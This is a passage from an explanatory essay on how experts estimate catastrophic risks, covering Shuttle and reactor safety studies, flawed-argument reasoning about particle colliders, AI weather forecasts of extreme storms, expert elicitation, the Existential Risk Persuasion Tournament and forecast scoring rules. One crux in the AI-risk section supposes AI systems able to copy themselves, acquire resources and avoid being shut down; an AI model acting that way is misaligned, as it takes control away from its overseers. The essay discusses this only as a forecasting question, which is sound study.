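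In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), NASA's Teri Hamlin used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at each stage of the programme. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. collectSPACE, a space news site, reported it as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. By either account, the engineers had also been much too optimistic. But if the risk was that high, NASA had only about a 7% to 12% chance of completing 24 flights before its first loss, so either it was lucky or the recalculated figures are somewhat too high.

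Formal assessments of the Shuttle's risk had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before the Challenger accident, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have found. The difference came mostly from causes that engineers recognised only after the Challenger and Columbia accidents. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a safety directive. More debris then began to hit the Shuttle, which raised the risk by about 80%. A piece of foam from the tank later broke through Columbia's wing.

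Some other rockets also had a higher actual risk than known risk. The actual risk was about ten times the known risk for the early Soviet Soyuz family, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for Delta, because engineers had built it from the earlier Thor rocket and had already replaced the parts that made Thor fail. In all these programmes, the chance of a loss halved after about 40 flights as engineers fixed the faults that flights exposed. Forecasters cannot correct a model this way for an event that can happen only once.

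### Nuclear reactors

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, the first full-scale modern risk assessment. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the estimated rate. If the estimate had been right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in that time.

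Benjamin and colleagues argue that the study was roughly right about the dangers it covered. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked the instruments to see what was happening, a problem the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, they took dangerous actions of a kind that risk analyses then left out. Only Fukushima came from a known risk, and counting it alone gives a rate of 1 accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the estimate. But people who live near a reactor care about accidents from every cause. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the estimate.

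The comparison has weaknesses in both directions. The study covered American reactors, but Chernobyl had a Soviet design. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, though, so counting reactors rather than accidents gives five in 15,000. The tsunami there flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once, much like the flood in the pump room.

### Ranking the weak points

Many engineers reply that nobody should read these numbers as predictions. The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell writes in an article on "black swans" and "perfect storms" that quantifying a risk is meant to help people manage it and does not let them predict accidents. She objects that companies and governments use both phrases as excuses to wait for an accident before acting. She recommends watching for near misses, strengthening the system, planning the response and checking whether an organisation's incentives encourage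 mistakes. NASA similarly said its Shuttle assessment was meant to find strengths and weaknesses in the design.

A model can rank causes correctly even when errors make its prediction useless. In De Persis and colleagues' illustration, one of the four causes has an average probability of 6.8% and accounts for most of the 8.8%. If every input were twice as high, that cause would still come first, and engineers would know what to fix.

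But a ranking covers only the causes on the list, and it goes wrong when someone badly underrates one of them. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely improved during its first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes. The large improvements came after the two accidents, each of which made its cause obvious. The eroded seals support Paté-Cornell's advice about near misses, since they were visible long before the boosters' weakness was ranked correctly.

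Ranking also doesn't help when the decision is whether to do something at all. Before physicists start a new particle collider, they need to know whether the total risk of it destroying the Earth is low enough, because they couldn't fix its weak points afterward.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very low calculated probability should not be taken at face value, because it holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. The laws of probability then give

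$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A safety report supplies only $P(X \mid A)$. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9}\times 0.999 + 10^{-3}\times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The resulting probability is one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

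A 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors of calculation, model and theory. A calculation error cost NASA a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model. The bomb released 15 megatons, against a predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because no one yet knew that radioactivity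 heats the planet.

Ord and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than reported. They agree that this is true of risks in general, but almost any other value is higher than one in a billion. The second is that their argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. They also accept that their own argument may be wrong, but even with a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in the example would rise to about one in 10 million.

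The weakest part of the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which nobody can measure. Changing that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the final estimate from one in a million to two in a billion. So the formula gives a good reason to distrust "one in a billion", but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

### Particle colliders

Physicists had worried that collisions might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. One analysis used a version of Hut and Rees's argument from cosmic rays to put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated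 risk.

Ord and colleagues also point to an actual flaw in the collider's safety argument, which had ignored the anthropic shadow. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this. Their correction still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. If the shadow's critics are right, the flaw was less serious than Ord and colleagues thought, but the experts had still missed the question.

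The main concern about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was black holes. Ord and colleagues asked how low the risk would have to be to be acceptable with 6.5 billion lives at stake. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for such confidence without further argument, and thought the safety report should not settle the question.

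They praised the report's main analysis of black holes, though, because it used three arguments. The first was that any black hole would quickly evaporate. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes created by cosmic rays would already have done damage. If that was wrong too, a black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

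Three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, would all fail only once in a billion times. This is the same calculation as for the emergency pumps, and it has the same weakness, since a mistake in physics shared by all three arguments would make them fail together, as the flood did to the pumps. The collider has since run for years without harm, which is evidence against a large risk but isn't enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

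### Simulating weather that has not happened

Meteorologists can also use a model to generate cases missing from the historical record. In 2021 the Canadian village of Lytton reached 49.6 °C, 5.2 °C above a regional record set in 1941. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* (Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) warns that extreme value statistics can make such an event appear impossible when the record is short.

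Older records sometimes help. September 2024 was Oxford's wettest month in more than 200 years, but September 1774 was about 15% wetter than any other month in the city's record. Researchers can also ask what a real storm would do somewhere else. One group studied what would happen if the rain that caused the 2021 floods in central Europe fell over different parts of the Netherlands. Disaster planners can use these scenarios, called storylines, without giving them a probability.

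Simulations can go beyond the historical record because their physical equations are not limited to values already observed. *Assessing Catastrophes*, a review of dragon kings, black swans and grey swans, describes how Lin and Emanuel used physical models to estimate storm surges larger than any in a city's history. They called these events grey swans, but insisted that a forecast of one is useful only if it includes a probability, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year.

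Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their simulation, it turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and became stronger than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They produced similar results from four other hurricanes. These simulations show what kinds of storms could happen, but not how often they would.

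Kelder and colleagues point out that all these methods depend on how realistic the weather model is. Forecasters can at least check weather models against the real atmosphere every day.

### AI forecasts of storms beyond the training data

AI weather models learn from a reconstruction of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, so it is less clear what they will do when a storm exceeds anything in that history. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. For some versions, they removed every period with a tropical cyclone of roughly category 3 or stronger. They then tested all the versions on 20 category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

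The versions trained without strong storms failed to forecast them. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they at first forecast that the storm would weaken, and none of their forecasts had its pressure falling below 980 hectopascals. Versions trained on the full data nearly always forecast a pressure below 970, the threshold for category 5. Removing the same amount of data at random made little difference, so the missing storms were the cause. The failing versions forecast ordinary weather as well as the others did, so a forecaster would have had no warning that they were unreliable.

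But when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast some category 5 storms there, apparently by learning from the other ocean. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, found something similar on land for the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around the city, where the highest figure in the training data was 33 mm. Two of three AI models forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The researchers found stronger storms of the same kind in the training data for other regions, and no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones.

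In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that a leading physics-based model still beat AI models on record-breaking weather. Other researchers objected to the comparison because those AI models gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise the average squared error, which makes them forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If the temperature is equally likely to reach 42 °C or 36 °C, the best such forecast is 39 °C, which will look too mild whenever a record is broken. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adjusted for this and found that the AI forecasts usually contained more information about extremes, including records.

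Newer AI models produce many forecasts, which together give probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two of them with Europe's leading set of physics-based forecasts on record heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also found that AI did better on record heat and cold at almost every range from two to ten days, though its advantage shrank for the most extreme winds. They also found that the ranking of older AI models could reverse depending on which reconstruction of the weather was treated as the truth.

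*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI model gave better probabilities for hurricane paths than physics-based forecasts did in about 90% of the storms compared in 2025, but still underestimated peak winds. Google DeepMind corrected much of this weakness by also training a model on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model's wind forecasts beat those of a specialised American hurricane model. It can also produce 1,000 forecasts of a storm instead of the usual 50, which helps with rare outcomes because one with a 1 in 500 chance will usually not appear in any of 50 forecasts.

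These results overturn the general claim that AI fails on extremes, but they do not contradict the 2025 experiment. A local heat record may be ordinary weather somewhere else in the training data. The cyclone model did well partly because its developers gave it more examples of strong storms, but there are no real examples to add for a storm stronger than any on Earth since 1979. Hakim and Agrawal suggest training on simulated storms. The AI forecasts would then depend on how realistic those simulations are.

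## How do experts put numbers on catastrophes, and how far do they agree?

Many risk models contain numbers that are only specialists' opinions. Estimates for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic may have to rest almost entirely on such opinions. Researchers have therefore developed expert elicitation, which is more careful than asking a few well-known people for a figure.

The organisers first define the event, then recruit specialists, ask each one for a probability or a range, and combine the answers. The definition matters a great deal. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run a large elicitation on human extinction, said that earlier estimates of "AI risk" covered everything from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). His team spent about six months on definitions,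 and its definition of an AI catastrophe was three pages long.

### Testing the specialists first

In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed what is now called the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer about ten calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis.

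For each quantity, an expert typically gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one. The three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If $p_i$ is the expected share for interval $i$ and $s_i$ is the actual share among $N$ questions, the mismatch is

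$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least as large as the one observed by chance. If, out of ten true answers, one falls below an expert's range, one above it, and four in each middle interval, the score is 0.83. If three fall below the range, three above it, and two in each middle interval, the expert is badly overconfident and the score is about 0.002.

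Experts could protect their calibration scores by giving very wide ranges, so the organisers also score informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a threshold. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, and informativeness scores usually differ much less, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration. According to Cooke and Colson (2015), in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, experts score best by stating what they really believe, at least when there are many questions.

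In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting the experts by their performance gave more accurate and more informative results overall than weighting them equally, and a better combined score for accuracy and informativeness in all but one study.

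That comparison favours performance weights, because the same questions set the weights and test them. It is fairer to set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest, as Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* explains. When Colson and Cooke did this with 80% of the questions for setting weights, performance weighting still beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. Most of its advantage came from narrower ranges, and its calibration was somewhat worse than equal weighting's. So testing experts seems worthwhile, though Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding.

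The method works best when the calibration questions resemble the question of interest. One group used it to estimate whether invasive carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie, and fish biologists can answer many similar questions. Nobody can write ten such questions about human extinction. Even good calibration questions measure only how often the truth falls outside an expert's 90% range, so they can't show whether the expert can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

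### Rounds of discussion

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each specialist answers privately, a coordinator circulates the answers and reasons without names, and everyone answers again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. In an early study, seven specialists estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, but their final answers were much closer together.

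In a Delphi exercise, people's estimates may move closer together because they have learned something or because they don't want to be the odd one out. We can't tell which from the narrower range alone. The method also doesn't check whether anyone in the group is good at estimating, so organisers sometimes combine discussion with tests of accuracy.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

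Forecasting tournaments normally rely on quick results to identify and reward good forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works poorly for extinction, because results come slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tried an adapted version from June to October 2022. According to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, the participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate change or extinction risk in general.

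The tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* had 59 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. The Black Death would not have counted as a catastrophe, because its deaths, about 20% of the world's people, were spread over several decades.

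The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone gave forecasts and reasons privately.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and specialists with other specialists, and then revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and specialists argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team read other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

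The organisers set money aside to pay for accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030. Teammates also voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For forecasts about 2100, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what another group will say. Karger's team had earlier tried this on 1,500 members of the public, using short-term questions whose answers they could check. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people paid for neither. However, reciprocal scoring would also reward someone for predicting a mistake that the whole group shares. The headline results are the participants' own beliefs, which they were not paid for.

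The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. For AI and nuclear war, the specialists are people who work on the subject in question.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
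| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | About 0.004% | 1 |

The two groups disagreed about events that have never happened, but agreed almost exactly about asteroids and other natural causes of extinction. They put that risk at about 1 in 2 million a year, well within the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's survival so far. This is evidence against the idea that specialists exaggerate every danger or can't handle small numbers. Astral Codex Ten notes that the groups were also close on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency.

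There was less agreement about the relative size of the dangers. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from an engineered disease at 0.01%, about a seventh of the figure for nuclear war. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from engineered diseases at about 30 times the risk from nuclear war. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, a wider category than extinction, but that probably explains only part of the reversal. A government with a fixed budget for preventing extinction would divide it very differently depending on which estimates it used.

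The groups did agree on some questions about nuclear war. Williams reports that both saw about a 6% chance that, by 2100, world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within three years. Most teams thought nuclear war was the most likely cause. But several teams cited the same 2022 study of how nuclear war would affect farming, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the estimate is right.

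### Why few people changed their minds

In the first stage, the AI specialists' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger put little weight on even this change. News about AI safety could have caused it, and many people left during the tournament. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

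Some participants blamed the format. One said they had too little contact with an anonymous team of about a dozen people, and that replies often took more than a week. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, wrote that 59 questions were too many to argue about each one thoroughly, and that none of the specialists McCluskey met had substantial expertise in machine learning. Karger thought some exchanges were excellent, but recalled others in which specialists based their forecasts on Ord's book and superforecasters replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

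The specialists were also not typical of their fields. About 500 people applied, and the organisers chose from those willing to spend four months on the project. People who already thought extinction fairly likely had more reason to apply. Among the specialists, 42% said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and members of that movement often work on extinction risks. The 3% figure is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers generally believed. It also dates from before the release of ChatGPT, although when the organisers asked a few participants again in May 2023, most of them kept their forecasts.

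Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks as well. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, but it could also come from a belief about AI alone, if AI makes other weapons easier to build. The specialists also expected more change that wasn't harmful. Their median estimate of the chance of a self-sustaining space colony by 2100 was 12.5%, compared with 3% for the superforecasters.

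Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when the result was unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. This explanation is plausible, but an unbiased person who expects AI to become dangerous suddenly, after years of ordinary progress, would give the same pattern of forecasts.

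The organisers also found that people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is only modest evidence for the lower figures, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Anyone whose views are close to the group's median can therefore guess it more easily, whether or not the group is right.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI

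The institute next tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute) describes the project, which brought together 22 specialists and general forecasters with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. Existential catastrophe included permanent collapse as well as extinction (Matthews, 2024). Collapse meant that the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

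Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project. The researchers had considered four possible explanations for the disagreement: people might not have engaged with each other's arguments, might expect different things in the next few years, might expect different things in the long run, or might see the world in fundamentally different ways. Karger thinks the evidence favours the last two. By the end, most participants understood the other side's arguments and still disagreed.

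To test the second explanation, the groups looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change people's minds about 2100. One was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, a group that tests AI systems, would conclude that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate to about 1%, but they thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening. For the concerned group, another crux was a long war between major powers, perhaps because governments would then rush to develop AI. The best crux anyone found would close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

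The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that one of a broader set of disasters would happen within the next thousand years. This set included extinction and the loss of half the population with a large fall in wellbeing. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, about 19 times their estimate for this century. The broader definition accounts for some of the difference, but the sceptics also seem to expect most of the danger after 2100, so much of the disagreement is about when AI would become dangerous.

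This explains the disagreement without settling it, since both sides could watch the same events until 2030 and keep most of their original views.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they were asked for a percentage, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the specialists.

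The researchers then questioned the same people again, this time listing ten events with known probabilities, including heads or tails on a fair coin (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random American newborn becoming president (1 in 10 million). They asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction, 750,000 times lower than the earlier answer, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, 600,000 times lower.

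The researchers changed the form of the answer and supplied examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the survey how much each change contributed. When they later removed the least likely events from the list, several respondents again chose the lowest number on it. Karger suggests that such people may only mean that extinction is very unlikely, which often becomes 1% or 2% when people answer in percentages. Karger also recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

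The graduates' other answers also suggest that they had not thought through the numbers. Their median year for extinction was 2500, and their median for the number of people yet to be born was 9 billion. Williams points out that 9 billion is too low even if extinction came in 2500, because about 130 million people are born each year.

The institute had not asked the tournament's superforecasters and specialists the "1 in X" question when it published these results. One of its employees, commenting personally on the announcement, expected a smaller effect on them, because specialists had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect could matter. A thousandfold reduction would lower the superforecasters' estimate for AI from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

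Errors in small probabilities also tend to push estimates upwards. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, a person can easily overestimate it by a whole percentage point but can't underestimate it by more than 0.01 percentage points. A few such overestimates can dominate an average. If 95 people say 1 in 10,000 and five say 10%, the average is about 0.5%, while the median stays at 1 in 10,000. Using the median limits the effect of a few wild answers, but it doesn't help if most people use percentages loosely.

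Researchers can test different ways of asking for probabilities on rare events whose frequency they know. During an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger asked her for the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting. She first put it below one in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment of this kind in 2024, and the first few hundred responses suggested that some ways of asking give more accurate answers. A method that improves estimates for lightning may help less with AI, for which nobody can look up the answer. Karger proposes intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, to see how far the improvement carries over.

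### What a tenfold disagreement means

If one group says 3% and another 0.38%, at least one of them is far from the best estimate the evidence allows, but the difference does not show which. Superforecasters have a track record on questions about the next year or two, while specialists know more about the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

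The truth need not lie between the two groups' estimates, and averaging them can hide how little the groups agree. The 22 participants formed two groups, with medians of 20% and 0.12%. The midpoint is about 10%, which few people in either group would have defended. The geometric mean is 1.5%, so the choice of averaging method changes the answer more than sixfold. Cooke's weights would be a better way to choose between the groups, but they need calibration questions that resemble the event.

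The statistical intervals around such medians can make the forecasts look more precise than they are. For total extinction risk, the upper end of the 95% interval was only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. These intervals show how precisely the sample measured its group's median, not how unsure each person was or how far the whole group might be from the truth.

Large disagreements matter when they would change a decision. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used both groups' forecasts of biological disasters to ask whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, and Rodriguez says the choice of group made a big difference to the results. Karger advises trying both sets of numbers and being less confident in any conclusion that depends on the choice. A government willing to pay for protection against any extinction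 risk above 0.1% could act on either group's estimate for AI, but one that acted only on risks of at least 1% would first have to decide whom to believe.

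## Can anyone tell whether such a forecast was good?

A government choosing between two groups of forecasters would normally compare their track records. Tournament organisers do this with scoring rules, which turn each probability into a grade once the outcome is known.

The best-known rule comes from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, the Brier score is

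$$(p-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not. Under both rules, as written here, lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and another gives 90%.

| Forecast | Brier, if it rains | Brier, if it stays dry | Log, if it rains | Log, if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
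| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The bolder forecaster does better if it rains and much worse if it stays dry. Both rules are "proper", which means that people get the best average score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% can expect a Brier score of $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$ for saying so, and 0.25 for saying 90%. The incentive weakens if only the top few forecasters win a prize, because exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chance of winning.

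### One quiet year

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance this year, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. The second forecaster has the better (lower) score, but would also have had it 99 times out of 100 if the true chance had been 1%.

It is fairer to compare the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to what happened. One gave a quiet year a 99% chance and the other 99.9%, a ratio of 1.009. After a quiet year, someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right should favour the 99.9% forecast by 50.2% to 49.8%.

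If the catastrophe happens, the 1% forecast will have given it ten times the probability that the 0.1% forecast did. The logarithmic scores, 4.6 and 6.9, show this difference much more clearly than the Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998. But the better score wouldn't show that 1% was a good forecast, since a pessimist who gives every disaster a 50% chance would have beaten both.

### How long a record would have to be

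Forecasters could in principle make up for this with a long record. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, calculate how long it would have to be. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always reports the true probability, and G does the same except that G never goes below 1%. G's forecast for a one-in-a-million event is therefore 10,000 times too high.

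Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to forecast on the order of a hundred million events with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of having the better record.

F and G differ only on the 1% of events with a true probability below G's floor, $\epsilon$. F's advantage is small even on those events, and averaged over all events it is about $\epsilon^2/4$ per question with the logarithmic score and $\epsilon^3/3$ with the Brier score. Luck typically moves a single score by thousands of times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor dropped the constants because they wanted only orders of magnitude. With the constants, the totals are about two billion and two trillion.

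These enormous numbers arise because F and G forecast different events, so one may simply have had luckier questions. In a tournament everyone answers the same questions. F and G then get identical scores on every event with a true probability of at least 1%, and the luck on those questions cancels. If $d$ is F's average lead per question and $s$ is the standard deviation of that lead, the number of questions that gives F a 95% chance of being ahead is roughly

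$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.645\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

With the logarithmic score, $s$ is about $\epsilon/2$, so $N \approx 10.8/\epsilon^2$. With the Brier score, $s$ is about $\epsilon^2/\sqrt{3}$, so $N \approx 8.1/\epsilon^2$. The table gives the results for a floor of 1%.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average lead per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Typical effect of luck on one forecaster's score | 0.5 | 0.2 |
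| Questions needed if F and G answer different ones | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Typical variation in F's lead on a shared question | 0.005 | 0.00006 |
| Questions needed if F and G answer the same ones | 110,000 | 80,000 |

The last row uses a bell-curve approximation, and the exact figures are somewhat higher. Only about five events with a true probability below 1% would happen in a record of that length, so a little bad luck could still put F behind.

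Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling G's kind of error "simply empirically undetectable", because the same-question test cuts the number of questions needed by a factor of many thousands. About 109,000 of the 110,000 questions don't help distinguish F from G, so an organiser who asked only about events with a true probability below 1% would need about 1,100. That is still far more than any tournament on catastrophes has asked, and the organiser would have to know in advance which events were that rare.

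### Three hundred comparable questions

Telling whether events of one kind have a chance nearer 1% or 0.1% takes fewer questions. Suppose forecasters answer 300 questions about comparable, independent rare events, and none of the events happens. The probability of that result would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, if each event had a 1% chance, and $0.999^{300}$, or 74%, if each had a 0.1% chance. The result is therefore about 15 times as likely under 0.1% as under 1%. This is the rule of three applied to many events instead of many years.

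The total logarithmic scores differ by 2.7, the natural logarithm of 15, so the logarithmic score measures exactly this kind of evidence. If just one of the 300 events happened, the odds would fall to about 1.5 to 1. Telling 0.1% from 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 questions where the event didn't happen.

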